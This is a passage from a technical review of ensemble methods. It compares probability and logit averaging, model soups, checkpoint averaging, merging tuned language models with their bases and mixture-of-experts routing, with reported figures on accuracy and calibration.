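| CIFAR-10, dropout | 85.8% | 70.6% | 77.1% | 15.2% | 8.6% |
| CIFAR-10, mixture | 89.7% | 69.9% | 79.3% | 19.8% | 10.4% |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 90.2% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 6.8% | 2.7% |
| Clothing, deep ensemble | 93.0% | 86.9% | 90.1% | 6.3% | 3.3% |
| Digits, deep ensemble | 99.1% | 98.3% | 98.9% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs, deep ensemble | 94.7% | 92.6% | 96.5% | 2.6% | 2.1% |

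In all sixteen combinations of dataset and method, averaging logits raised mean confidence and lowered ECE, and accuracy changed by at most 0.11 percentage points. But all sixteen were already underconfident, because the networks had trained with strong regularisation (heavy dropout and distorted images). On traffic signs, logit averaging turned an underconfident ensemble into an overconfident one, although ECE still fell slightly. With weaker regularisation, the CIFAR-10 ensemble was slightly overconfident even when Njieutcheu Tassi averaged probabilities (89.3% confidence and 88.0% accuracy), so averaging logits would probably have made it more overconfident.

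The jump on noisy images is much larger than the increases in the table. The thesis attributes it to the size of the logits, which noise can inflate. Suppose three dropout runs disagree about a noisy digit that could be a 3, a 5 or an 8. One run has a logit of 12 for "3", another has 6 for "5" and the third has 6 for "8", with zeros elsewhere. Each run gives its own answer a probability close to 100%, so averaging the probabilities gives "3" only 33%, which reflects the disagreement. Averaging the logits gives 4, 2 and 2, with zeros for the other seven digits, so "3" gets 71%.

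In the thesis, the CIFAR-10 ensemble's mean confidence on noisy images rose from about 50% to 85% when it averaged logits instead of probabilities. With probabilities averaged, its mean confidence on correctly classified images was 96.4%, about 44 points higher than on noisy ones. With logits averaged, the gap was at most about 15 points, because confidence can't exceed 100%.

Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues therefore recommend averaging probabilities in safety-critical applications, where separating right answers from wrong ones matters most. They recommend averaging logits only to improve the calibration of underconfident models on test data. The advice is sensible, but mean confidences don't show how many wrong answers would pass a given threshold. If confidence rises on all inputs without changing how they rank by confidence, a higher threshold restores the original separation. A direct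 test would compare error rates among the answers accepted under each averaging method.

### Members with larger logits

The size of each member's logits also determines its influence. Suppose two networks give the animal photograph logits of 0, 2 and 1, so both predict "dog". A third has logits of 20, 10 and 0, ten times the first network's original values, and still ranks "cat" first. Averaging the three sets of probabilities gives "dog" 44% and "cat" 39%. Averaging the logits gives "cat" 88%, even though two of the three networks predict "dog". One member can change the logit average this much because logits have no upper limit, whereas its effect on the probability average is limited because a probability can't exceed 1.

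Temperature scaling can make the members' influence on the average more equal. Under logit averaging, dividing member i's logits by its own temperature Tᵢ is the same as changing its weight from λᵢ to λᵢ/Tᵢ, so calibrating each member reduces the weight of those with inflated logits.

Kumar and colleagues, in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, studied pairs of models in which a standard model generally did better on data like its training set and a robust model did better on shifted data. A standard model may, for example, recognise waterbirds partly by the water behind them, which stops working when the backgrounds change. If the standard model's logits are much larger than the robust model's, adding the two gives the standard model's predictions, including its mistakes on shifted data.

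Across 14 datasets, the mean accuracies were:

| Model or combination | Ordinary data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 88.6% | 64.3% |
| Robust model | 86.9% | 74.6% |
| Combined without calibration | 89.4% | 73.1% |
| Combined with weights tuned on ordinary data | similar to calibrated | 72.1% |
| Calibrated on ordinary data, then probabilities averaged | 90.0% | 74.7% |

Tuning the weights for accuracy on ordinary data worked worst of the three combinations on shifted data, presumably because the standard model's shortcuts help on ordinary data. Calibrating first worked best, though it barely beat the robust model on average over all 14 datasets. Its advantage was clearer on 11 natural shifts, such as photographs from new places, where it reached 74.5% against the robust model's 72.3%. On three artificial datasets that reverse a misleading clue, its accuracy on shifted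 data fell between those of the two models.

Kumar and colleagues also proved that adding logits gives the lowest possible error rate if the two models are calibrated, their outputs are independent given the true class, and all classes are equally common. Yet in their experiments, averaging probabilities was slightly more reliable than adding logits on shifted data. A likely reason is that the models' calibration on ordinary data didn't carry over to the shifted data. The standard model's ECE rose from 1.6% to 11.3% under the shift, and the robust model's rose from 2.3% to 6.8%. The standard model could be more confident than the robust model while being less accurate.

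*Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles* (Burenko and Vetrov, 2026) also tested ensembles with very different members, combining networks that used only sound with networks that used only pictures. On CREMA-D, a collection of audio and video clips of actors expressing emotions, logit averaging was the most accurate rule at every ensemble size tested, from two to eight. Calibrating the members before averaging their probabilities closed part of the gap with logit averaging.

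That partial improvement suggests that averaging the probabilities of overconfident networks does little more than count votes. When the probabilities are all close to 1, a network with a logit lead of 6 has almost the same influence as one with a lead of 12, even if the larger lead reflects stronger evidence. Calibration moves the probabilities away from 1 and restores some of the difference. The larger logits evidently helped on CREMA-D, but on noisy images they came from the noise. Burenko and Vetrov also report that their logit averages were well calibrated without temperature scaling.

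### Averaging logits during training

All these experiments combined separately trained members. Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, instead averaged logits during training. They used recordings of the brain's magnetic field to identify what a person was hearing or imagining. Single recordings are very noisy, so one network processed several recordings of the same sound, word or digit, and the training loss depended only on the average of its logits. For comparison, they trained the network on single recordings and averaged its probabilities afterwards.

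With ten recordings, training on the average raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies for each class) from about 8% to 24% in identifying 39 speech sounds. With 100 recordings, it reached 64%, compared with 11% for averaging afterwards and 47% for the winner of a 2025 competition on the task. But the network's probabilities for single recordings became much less trustworthy. The ECE figures were:

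| Task | One recording, trained on the average | One recording, trained singly | Ten recordings, trained on the average | Ten recordings, trained singly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 speech sounds | 89.9% | 2.1% | 3.6% | 12.4% |
| Voiced or unvoiced sound | 27.6% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 18.5% |
| Ten common words | 62.6% | 4.7% | 16.2% | 27.2% |
| Ten imagined digits | 71.5% | 15.6% | 36.4% | 28.5% |

The ECE of 89.9% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. For an overconfident model, ECE should be close to mean confidence minus accuracy, as it is in the other three tasks. For speech sounds, Özdogan and colleagues report a mean confidence of 66% and a balanced accuracy of 6% on single recordings, a gap of about 60 points. The ECE may come from a model trained on groups of a different size than the model behind the other two figures. Even an ECE of 60% would make the single-recording probabilities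 useless as they stand.

A network trained on the average of its predictions can be right about a group of recordings but badly overconfident about each one. Suppose a rare sound has a base rate of 10% and a common one has 90%. Ten independent recordings of one sound are each twice as probable if it is the rare one. A calibrated prediction from one recording gives the rare sound odds of 2 to 9, or 18%. Averaging the probabilities or logits of ten such predictions still gives 18%, but the correct odds from all ten recordings are 1,024 to 9, or 99%. The network can reach an average of 99% only by giving the rare sound 99% on each recording, far more than the 18% that one recording justifies.

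The example also suggests why averaging afterwards did so badly on speech sounds, effectively predicting only the four most common ones. Averaging the logits of the singly trained network would have had the same weakness. The experiment changed both the averaging rule and when the averaging happened, so it can't show that averaging logits is better than averaging probabilities when the training is the same.

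Training on the average logit also lets the individual outputs vary. If "yes" is correct, two outputs with logits of 2 and 2 have the same joint log loss, 0.13, as outputs with logits of 6 and −2. The mean of their separate losses is 0.13 in the first case and 1.06 in the second. Because the training objective treats both cases the same, it doesn't keep each output's own probabilities accurate.

Jeffares and colleagues (2023) found that training the members of a deep ensemble jointly did consistently worse than training them separately. They attributed this to the members learning predictions whose differences cancel out on the training data but not on new data. Özdogan and colleagues reply that such differences don't by themselves improve the joint loss, and that the diversity their network learned carried over to new recordings. Joint training may have worked for them because their network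 used the same parameters for every recording, so it couldn't develop separate members with opposite biases.

The group predictions made with more confidence were often more accurate. When Özdogan and colleagues sorted the voiced-or-unvoiced predictions by confidence, the network trained on the average had a balanced accuracy of 97% in the most confident tenth and 52% in the least confident. The singly trained network had 70% in its most confident tenth and about 50% everywhere else. For imagined digits, the singly trained network did better in the top tenth, with 96% compared with 86% for the other network. For words, the two networks had similar balanced accuracy in the top tenth, at 93% and 90%.

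### Which rule for which purpose

The results favour different rules for different purposes:

| Test | Accuracy | Calibration or log loss | Telling right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues, balanced classes | no clear difference | no clear difference | not reported |
| Buchanan and colleagues, long-tailed classes | logits, with a corrective loss | not reported | not reported |
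| Razafindralambo and colleagues | not reported | depends on the data | not reported |
| Njieutcheu Tassi | no clear difference | logits, for underconfident models | probabilities, especially on noisy images |
| Kumar and colleagues, shifted data | probabilities, slightly | not compared | not compared |
| Burenko and Vetrov | logits | logits well calibrated | not reported |
| Özdogan and colleagues, groups of recordings | logits in training, except for digits | logits in training, except for digits | logits in training for speech sounds and voicing, probabilities for digits |

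A lower ECE alone is a weak reason to average logits, because fitting a temperature after averaging probabilities can also correct underconfidence. Higher accuracy on held-out data, as with the sound and picture networks, is a better reason. Even then, logit averaging still needs testing on noisy or unfamiliar inputs, where one member with inflated logits can hide the others' disagreement.

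## Experiments on averaging weights

Weight averaging turns several models into a single network that nobody has trained, so its accuracy and its confidence both need checking.

### How to make a soup

Wortsman and colleagues start from one pre-trained network and fine-tune it many times, varying settings such as the learning rate and the data augmentation. A uniform soup is the plain average of all the resulting parameters. One bad model can spoil it, so their main recipe is the greedy soup:

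1. Rank the models by accuracy on held-out data.
2. Start the soup with the most accurate one.
3. Average in the next model and measure held-out accuracy again.
4. Keep that model if accuracy has not fallen, and otherwise leave it out.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 to the end of the list.

On the held-out data, a greedy soup can't be less accurate than the best single model. But the recipe doesn't take confidence into account, so it can include a model that worsens calibration. A third recipe, the learned soup, fits the mixing weights and a temperature together by minimising log loss, which requires holding all the models in memory at once.

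Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned images, 72 times on ImageNet. They also tested the resulting models on five sets of shifted images, such as sketches. The greedy soup kept only five of the 72 models.

| Method | Accuracy, ImageNet | Accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 80.38% | 47.83% |
| Uniform soup | 79.97% | 51.45% |
| Greedy soup | 81.03% | 50.75% |
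| Logit ensemble | 81.19% | 50.77% |
| Greedy logit ensemble | 81.90% | 49.44% |

The greedy soup came within 0.16 points of the full ensemble on ImageNet and matched it on shifted images, though it takes only as much compute to run as one network. Choosing the ensemble's members greedily gave the best ImageNet accuracy but the smallest improvement on shifted images.

### Why the members must share a low-loss region

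Averaging the weights of two networks can give a useless network even when both compute the same function. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by adding the outputs of two hidden units, one that outputs x when x is positive and one that outputs −x when x is negative. Swapping the units changes the input weights from (1, −1) to (−1, 1) but not the function. Averaging the original and swapped networks gives input weights of (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every x.

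Separately trained networks arrange their hidden units in unrelated orders, so their weights don't correspond. Fine-tuning from a shared starting point largely avoids this problem, because each unit keeps roughly the role it had after pre-training. Wortsman and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues in which two networks started with the same random weights but were trained on the data in different orders. On harder data sets, a network with the average of their weights did no better than chance. When the two networks had shared the first part of their training, averaging their weights did not reduce accuracy.

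Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, describe the condition in terms of a loss barrier. Move in a straight line from one model's parameters to the other's, and record the highest loss on the way. The barrier is the amount by which this exceeds the loss of the worse model. They also give a bound. If C is the greatest curvature of the loss, then

loss of the average − mean loss of the two models ≤ (C/8) × (distance between them)²

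Halving the distance between two models therefore cuts the worst possible damage to a quarter.

Fine-tuning can still move models too far apart for averaging to work. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, high learning rates produced a clear barrier between models, while averaging two models fine-tuned at lower rates often gave a better model than either. The damage was clearest in text classification, where they fine-tuned each language model 32 times with learning rates that varied a thousandfold. For BERT-large on film-review sentiment, the uniform soup was right 50.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. The best single model reached 92.2% and the greedy soup 92.3%.

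The members of a soup need weights close enough together for their average to work as a model. This limits how much the members can differ, whereas a deep ensemble works because its members make different mistakes.

### The soup's logits

Let θ̄ = Σᵢ λᵢ θᵢ be the soup's parameters. If the members are close to the soup, a first-order expansion gives each member's logits as

f(x; θᵢ) ≈ f(x; θ̄) + (θᵢ − θ̄) · ∇f(x; θ̄)

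Now take the weighted average over the members. The differences θᵢ − θ̄ average to zero by the definition of θ̄, so the last term disappears:

Σᵢ λᵢ f(x; θᵢ) ≈ f(x; θ̄)

To first order, a soup behaves like a logit average, which can be more confident than its members are on average. Averaging the weights of overconfident models is therefore not guaranteed to soften their predictions the way averaging their probabilities does.

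The approximation ignores how the network's output bends as its parameters change. For two members with weights 1 − α and α, and with δ = θ₁ − θ₀ for the difference between their parameters, Wortsman and colleagues show that the missing part is about

average logits − soup logits ≈ ½α(1 − α) × δᵀ∇²f δ

The gap between the soup's logit and the members' mean logit grows with the square of the distance between the members. For example, suppose a network's logit for "yes" is the product of two weights. Members with weights (1, 3) and (3, 1) both have a logit of 3 and a confidence of 95.3%. Averaging their weights gives a soup with weights (2, 2), a logit of 4 and a confidence of 98.2%, so the soup is more confident than either member even though the members agree perfectly. If the members are half as far apart, at (1.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 1.5), the gap falls from 1 to 0.25. The soup's logit can also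 be lower than the mean. Members at (1, 1) and (3, 3) have logits of 1 and 9, with a mean of 5, while their soup again has a logit of 4.

### The loss gap between soup and ensemble

Wortsman and colleagues turn this difference in logits into a difference in log loss:

L(soup) − L(ensemble) ≈ ½α(1 − α) × [ −d²L(soup)/dα² + β² E(Var(Δf_Y)) ]

Here β multiplies all the logits, so it is an inverse temperature, and E is the mean over inputs. A positive result means the logit ensemble is better.

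The curvature term describes the loss along the line between the two members. If the loss is bowl-shaped there, its second derivative is positive and the term favours the soup.

The variance term always favours the ensemble. Δf is the difference between the members' logits for each answer, and Var measures how much that difference varies across answers Y drawn from the soup's probabilities. For the two networks that were given the animal photograph, the differences are −2 for cat, 1 for dog and 1 for fox. If a soup gave these animals 0.307, 0.506 and 0.186, the variance would be 1.92, and with α = ½ and β = 1 the term would add 0.24 to the gap. If it gave "dog" 0.98 and the others 0.01 each, nearly every draw would be "dog", so the variance would fall to 0.09 and the term would add only 0.01. The term is close to zero for any confident soup, whether or not its answer is right.

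The two terms are not independent. Log loss curves along the line even if the logits change linearly, and that part of the curvature equals the variance term. If a network is linear in its parameters, the two terms cancel exactly because its soup and its logit ensemble are the same. For other networks, any remainder comes from the logits being nonlinear in the parameters.

Wortsman and colleagues tested the formula on 21 pairs of models, each with 11 mixing weights. When they left out the highest learning rate, the formula's predictions correlated strongly with the real differences in loss and in error, and usually had the right sign. They chose β to minimize each soup's log loss, and fixing β at 1 made the error predictions much worse. The formula is therefore a good guide to which method will be more accurate, but it mostly compares the two after recalibration, so the soup's raw confidence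 has to be measured.

### The calibration test on CLIP

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned 20 CLIP models with identical settings and different random seeds. They compared uniform soups with ensembles, measuring calibration by expected calibration error with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. Both improved accuracy, but only the ensembles improved calibration.

Wortsman and colleagues describe their ensembles as averaging logits and mention no exception for this test, so the difference in calibration probably doesn't come from averaging probabilities. Averaging logits can also soften predictions when members disagree, as it does for the animal photograph. If the expansion above were exact, the soup would have the same logits as the ensemble and the same calibration, so the difference must come from the bending that the first-order argument leaves out. Perhaps the soup's logits were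 larger than the members' average, as in the example with weights of (2, 2). Comparing the two sets of logits directly would show whether they were.

The result comes from one kind of network fine-tuned on one data set, and it shows no improvement rather than a deterioration. A soup is also an ordinary network, so one can fit a temperature to its logits in the usual way.

However, a temperature can't recover the members' disagreement. When members with logits of 1 and 9 become a soup with a logit of 4, no one can tell from the 4 that they differed. Weight-averaged reward models, which score a language model's answers, lose this information too. An operator who keeps the original models can run them on selected inputs, but this takes as much compute as an ensemble on those inputs. SWAG also runs several networks, so it needs the same extra compute.

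### Averaging checkpoints from one training run

Weight averaging can also combine checkpoints, which are copies of one network saved at different points in training. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages checkpoints from late in training equally. An exponential moving average counts recent checkpoints more heavily. Each update replaces the average with, say, 99.8% of itself plus 0.2% of the current weights. The calibration results for these methods are better than the CLIP test would suggest.

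Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, compared moving averages with ordinary training on image classification. The averaged models were considerably better calibrated and coped much better with wrong labels in the training data. But the models differed in more than averaging, because the researchers stopped each averaged model before three quarters of the planned training, while the learning rate was still fairly high, and trained the ordinary network to the end.

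In *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) mainly studied failure prediction, which means using confidence to pick out wrong answers. They measured AUROC, which is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Network and data | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, SWA | ECE, ordinary | ECE, SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 93.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
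| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 95.6% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 84.9% | 86.7% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 86.2% | 87.7% | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

Averaging improved the ranking in every row and calibration in all but the last. In a sixth test, with DenseNet on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 2.8% to 1.0%.

The Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 shows that ranking can improve while ECE stays the same. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.90. Its ECE is 0.10, and its AUROC is 50% because its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A second model also gets 80 right. It gives 60 answers a confidence of 0.98, and 54 of them are right. It gives the other 40 a confidence of 0.78, and 26 of them are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.08 and 0.13,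 so ECE is again 0.10, but AUROC is now 69%. The second model is as overconfident as the first, but a reviewer who checks its 40 less confident answers will find 14 of the 20 mistakes.

Temperature scaling has the opposite effect. When Zhu and colleagues fitted a temperature on held-out data, AUROC fell slightly for all three networks on both data sets.

They attribute the gain from SWA to flat minima, regions where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. They argue that a right answer that survives such changes probably has a wide margin over the alternatives, while a wrong answer has a narrow one. The training schedule is a simpler explanation that may also account for part of the gain. They found that AUROC declined in the last phase of ordinary training even as accuracy kept rising. Their SWA runs branched off after 120 of the 200 passes through the data and followed a different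 learning-rate schedule, so they may have avoided some of that decline even without averaging.

The CLIP soup and the averaged checkpoints were compared with different baselines. The soup combined models from separate, finished runs and was compared with those same models. SWA replaced the last part of training and was compared with a network trained normally to the end. The CLIP test therefore doesn't show that weight averaging never helps calibration, but the checkpoint studies don't isolate averaging as the cause of the improvement.

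### Merging a language model with its base

With language models, the members of an average can be far from equal. A base model has learned only to predict text, and developers then tune it to follow instructions. On *GPQA*-style exam questions, this tuning hardly changes accuracy but raises confidence sharply, which worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 points and ECE by 13.1 points across six models. Adding the chat template, the formatting that separates a user's messages from the model's, raised ECE by another 2.7 points.

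Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tried to undo the damage by averaging each tuned model with its own base. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, tuning had raised the Gemma models' mean confidence from about 40% to over 90%. Their main method follows an arc, not a straight line, between the two sets of weights, but a plain average gave almost the same results. The table gives the halfway merge's results on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question. The last two columns give the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions.

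| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | ECE, merged | IFEval, tuned | IFEval, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.4% | 53.3% | 26.5% | 77.1% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 3.7% | 47.8% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.3% | 45.1% | 14.8% | 71.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9% | 19.1% | 4.9% | 73.0% | 23.7% |

Only the Llama merge fully recovered the base model's calibration. The Gemma-3-12B merge had an ECE of 26.5%, which is close to the midpoint between its parents and still very bad. Surprisingly, both Gemma merges and the Qwen merge were more accurate on MMLU-Pro than either of their parents. The Gemma-3-12B merge scored 44.1%, compared with 42.4% for the base model and 39.8% for the tuned model.

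Tuning enlarges a model's logits, which may explain why merging a tuned model with its base works better than averaging several tuned models. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question the base model has a logit of 1 (73% confidence) and tuning raises it to 4 (98%). If the merged model has roughly the average logit, 2.5, its confidence is 92%. Averaging two tuned models that both have a logit of 4 would leave it at 4, because averaging tuned models can lower confidence only where they disagree.

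On this account, a merge should inherit good calibration only from a parent that has it. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*, provide a test. They trained models on their own correct solutions to mathematics problems, then merged each one with its base. They took confidence from the probability of "yes" when they asked the model whether its answer was correct. These are three of the six models, with the ECE of each version:

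| Model | Base | Self-trained | Merged | Self-trained, then temperature-scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 49.6% | 49.4% | 49.2% | 38.1% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 9.3% | 27.3% | 24.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 19.6% | 17.9% | 19.0% | 11.7% |

Merging barely improved calibration for Llama-3-8B, because the base model was as badly calibrated as the trained model. For Qwen-3-8B, merging made calibration slightly worse, because the base model was worse calibrated than the trained one. In all six cases, the merged model's ECE was between those of its two parents or within 0.2 points of that range. However, when Yeom and colleagues also trained the models to judge their own answers, the merged Qwen-3-4B had an ECE of 17.6%, worse than both parents.

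For all six models, temperature scaling the self-trained version gave a lower ECE than merging it. Hu and colleagues object that scaling needs labelled examples for each task and can't improve accuracy. Both points are fair, and they make merging attractive to someone who has the weights but no labelled data. If labelled data is available and calibration is the main concern, temperature scaling is better, and it leaves the tuned model's behaviour alone.

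The halfway merges lost between 20 and 49 points on IFEval, a test of instruction-following. Mixing in a smaller share of the base can preserve instruction-following but still weaken safety training. With 10% of the base mixed in, Gemma-3-12B kept an IFEval score of 76.2%, but its score on ToxiGen, a test of whether a model avoids toxic text, fell from 86.4 to 58.2. Its ECE on MMLU-Pro was still 43%. Some of the Qwen merges scored slightly below their base on ToxiGen, although Hu and colleagues argue that a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. In any case, a company replacing its tuned model with a merge would need to compare the merge with the tuned model.

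## Experiments on mixture-of-experts routing

A mixture-of-experts model combines the outputs of its sub-networks internally, before it computes the probabilities of answers. Most people who use an open language model now use one with this design. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of LMArena's text leaderboard, which ranks chatbots by users' votes, was a mixture of experts.

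### Inside a sparse layer

An ordinary transformer layer includes a small network that processes each token separately. In a sparse MoE layer, the experts take its place. For a token with activations h, the layer computes

MoE(h) = Σᵢ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h), with g(h) = top-K(softmax(Wh))

Suppose the layer has four experts and K is 2:

1. The router multiplies h by its weight matrix W, which gives each expert a score: 2, 1, 0 and −1.
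2. The softmax turns the scores into 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032.
3. Top-K selection keeps the two largest values and sets the others to zero, so the last two experts never run.
4. Many models rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, which gives 0.731 and 0.269.
5. The two selected experts process h, and the layer adds up their outputs with these weights.

The sum goes on to the next layer, and the model applies a softmax over possible answers only at the end.

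### Why the theorems on averaged probabilities don't apply

The router's softmax assigns probabilities to experts rather than answers, and each expert produces only activations. The proof that an average is never more confident than its members are on average therefore doesn't apply here, because it requires each member to have its own answer probabilities.

Suppose the MoE layer is the last one, so the experts' outputs are logits for cat, dog and fox. One expert outputs 3, 3 and 0, and the other outputs 3, 0 and 3. Either expert's logits alone would give "cat" a probability of 48.8%. The weighted sum of the logits is 3, 2.19 and 0.81, which gives "cat" 64.2%. Averaging the two sets of probabilities with the same weights would give "cat" 48.8%.

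In this simplified case, the layer averages logits using weights that depend on the input. A real model usually has more nonlinear layers after this one, so even the results on logit averaging are only a rough guide.

Rescaling the weights in step 4 also affects confidence. Without it, the two weights sum to 0.881 and "cat" gets 61.1%, as if the model had used a temperature of 1.14. The more evenly the router spreads its weight across experts, the smaller this sum and the softer the result, although later layers can undo the effect.

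### Mixing the experts' probabilities

In an older design, each expert is a complete model and a gate mixes their answer probabilities:

p(c | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) pᵢ(c | x)

The limits on the confidence and log loss of averaged probabilities still apply here, because they hold separately for every input.

The theorem that averaging calibrated forecasts makes them underconfident assumes fixed weights, so it doesn't carry over to a mixture of experts, where the gate can add information of its own. The two forecasters who each give 0.8 to the outcome their signal points to are both right in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%. At a confidence of 0.8, the mixture would be right 96% of the time if the gate always picked the right forecaster when they disagreed, and 64% of the time if it always picked the wrong one. The same calibrated experts can make an underconfident or an overconfident mixture, depending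 on the gate.

Pavlitska, Keskin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Uncertainty Estimates from Mixtures of Experts for Semantic Segmentation*, tested this design on driving scenes, where the model labels every pixel. They trained one expert on urban images and another on highway images, froze both, and then trained a gate on all the images. On ambiguous scenes unlike the training images, the mixtures were more accurate than a plain average of the two experts and than a single network trained on all the images. The mixtures were also better calibrated on every measure except the largest gap in any one bin.

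The plain average was a weak baseline because it gives half the weight to the urban expert even on motorway images, which that expert never saw in training. A deep ensemble, whose members all train on all the data, would have been a stronger baseline. The single network trained on all the images, but the mixture runs two networks of that size.

### Dense transformers, sparse ones and ensembles of both

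Allingham and colleagues compared dense vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, with sparse versions that had 32 experts in each of a few late layers. They fine-tuned both kinds of pre-trained model on ImageNet. With one expert per patch, the sparse version took only slightly more computation than the dense one, but making one base-sized model sparse increased its size from about 100 million to 393 million parameters.

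The table shows their ImageNet results for six model sizes. The last two columns are for an average of two sparse models and for the efficient ensemble, which takes less compute.

| Size and patch width | Error, dense | Error, sparse | ECE, dense | ECE, sparse | ECE, two sparse models | ECE, efficient ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 32 pixels | 23.7% | 21.4% | 1.6% | 2.9% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
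| Base, 32 pixels | 18.7% | 16.9% | 2.2% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Base, 16 pixels | 15.7% | 14.3% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Large, 32 pixels | 15.4% | 15.1% | 2.5% | 3.6% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Large, 16 pixels | 13.4% | 12.9% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Huge, 14 pixels | 12.0% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 1.2% |

The sparse models made fewer errors at every size, but their ECE was 0.2 to 1.3 points higher. Their log loss was lower at four sizes, equal at one and slightly higher at another.

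The dense models' advantage in calibration didn't extend to other data, so routing evidently has no fixed effect on calibration. On CIFAR-10, the sparse models had lower ECE at three of five sizes and tied at one. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they had lower ECE at four sizes and tied at the fifth. For the large model with 16-pixel patches, ECE on the corrupted images was 3.4% for the sparse version and 5.0% for the dense one.

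The sparse models were also better than the dense ones at distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from images in other data sets, at every size but one. Allingham and colleagues suggest that dense models estimate how uncertain they are more accurately, while sparse models are better at ranking inputs by uncertainty.

Ensembling helped sparse and dense models about equally in log loss, ECE, detection of unfamiliar images and robustness to shifted data. This suggests that combining experts inside the network doesn't have the same effect as averaging predictions, since ensembling should otherwise have helped the sparse models less. Averaging two sparse models lowered ECE at every size. This suggests that the single models were overconfident, because averaging tends to raise accuracy and can't raise mean confidence.

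### An ensemble inside one network

Allingham and colleagues designed the efficient ensemble of experts to avoid part of the cost of running two sparse models:

1. The early layers process the image once.
2. At the first MoE layer, the network makes two copies of each patch's activations.
3. The 32 experts form two groups of 16, each with its own router, and each copy can use only one group.
4. The copies pass separately through the remaining layers, which share all parameters except those of the experts and routers.
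5. Each copy yields its own answer probabilities, and the network averages them.

The method used 30% to 45% less computation than an ensemble of two sparse models and nearly matched its log loss. For the base model with 32-pixel patches, the method's log loss was 0.622, compared with 0.620 for the ensemble. The method had a lower ECE than the ensemble at four of the six sizes.

Allingham and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They measured the difference between the two predictions using the average Kullback–Leibler divergence.

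| Version (base model, 32-pixel patches) | ECE | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sparse model, four experts per patch | 3.4% | one prediction |
| Two groups of experts, no copies | 3.4% | one prediction |
| Two copies, all experts shared | 2.8% | 0.000 |
| Two copies, 16 experts shared | 3.0% | 0.077 |
| Two copies, 8 experts shared | 2.1% | 0.122 |
| Two copies, no experts shared | 1.3% | 0.198 |

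Splitting the experts into groups did not improve calibration when the network still summed their outputs as activations. When each group fed its own prediction and the network averaged the probabilities, ECE fell by more than half. Making copies without separate groups helped little, because the two predictions were almost identical. The total number of experts stayed the same throughout, so these results are the clearest evidence here that where a model averages affects its confidence.

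### Making the router probabilistic

Li and Wicker observe that small disturbances can change which experts a router selects. When they added random noise to the inputs of Qwen's MoE layers, the overlap between the original and new selections fell to 0.53 at the highest noise level. Overlap here is the number of experts selected both times divided by the number selected at least once. An ordinary router does not account for how close the choice between experts is.

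Their main method replaces the router's fixed scores with a distribution of scores:

1. A small extra network reads the token and predicts a correction to each score, together with a covariance matrix. The matrix describes how uncertain the scores are and how their errors move together.
2. The router draws 35 sets of scores from the resulting normal distribution.
3. It applies the softmax to each set and averages the results.
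4. It selects the top K experts from this average.

The averaging applies only to the choice of experts, so the model still runs K experts and makes one prediction. Selecting experts separately for each draw would avoid a bias in the method but could activate many more experts. A second method predicts a temperature for each token, divides the router's scores by it and samples K experts from the resulting probabilities. Each method adds about 1% or less to the computation.

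Li and Wicker fine-tuned three language models on multiple-choice questions, then put the new routers into the ten layers most sensitive to noise. These are results on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions:

| Router | Granite, accuracy | Granite, ECE | Qwen, accuracy | Qwen, ECE | DeepSeek, accuracy | DeepSeek, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-K | 74.6% | 25.2% | 80.4% | 12.7% | 80.2% | 16.8% |
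| Random selection, fixed temperature | 71.6% | 10.7% | 81.7% | 10.2% | 80.8% | 14.6% |
| Dropout on the router | 73.4% | 3.7% | 79.8% | 6.4% | 79.4% | 10.3% |
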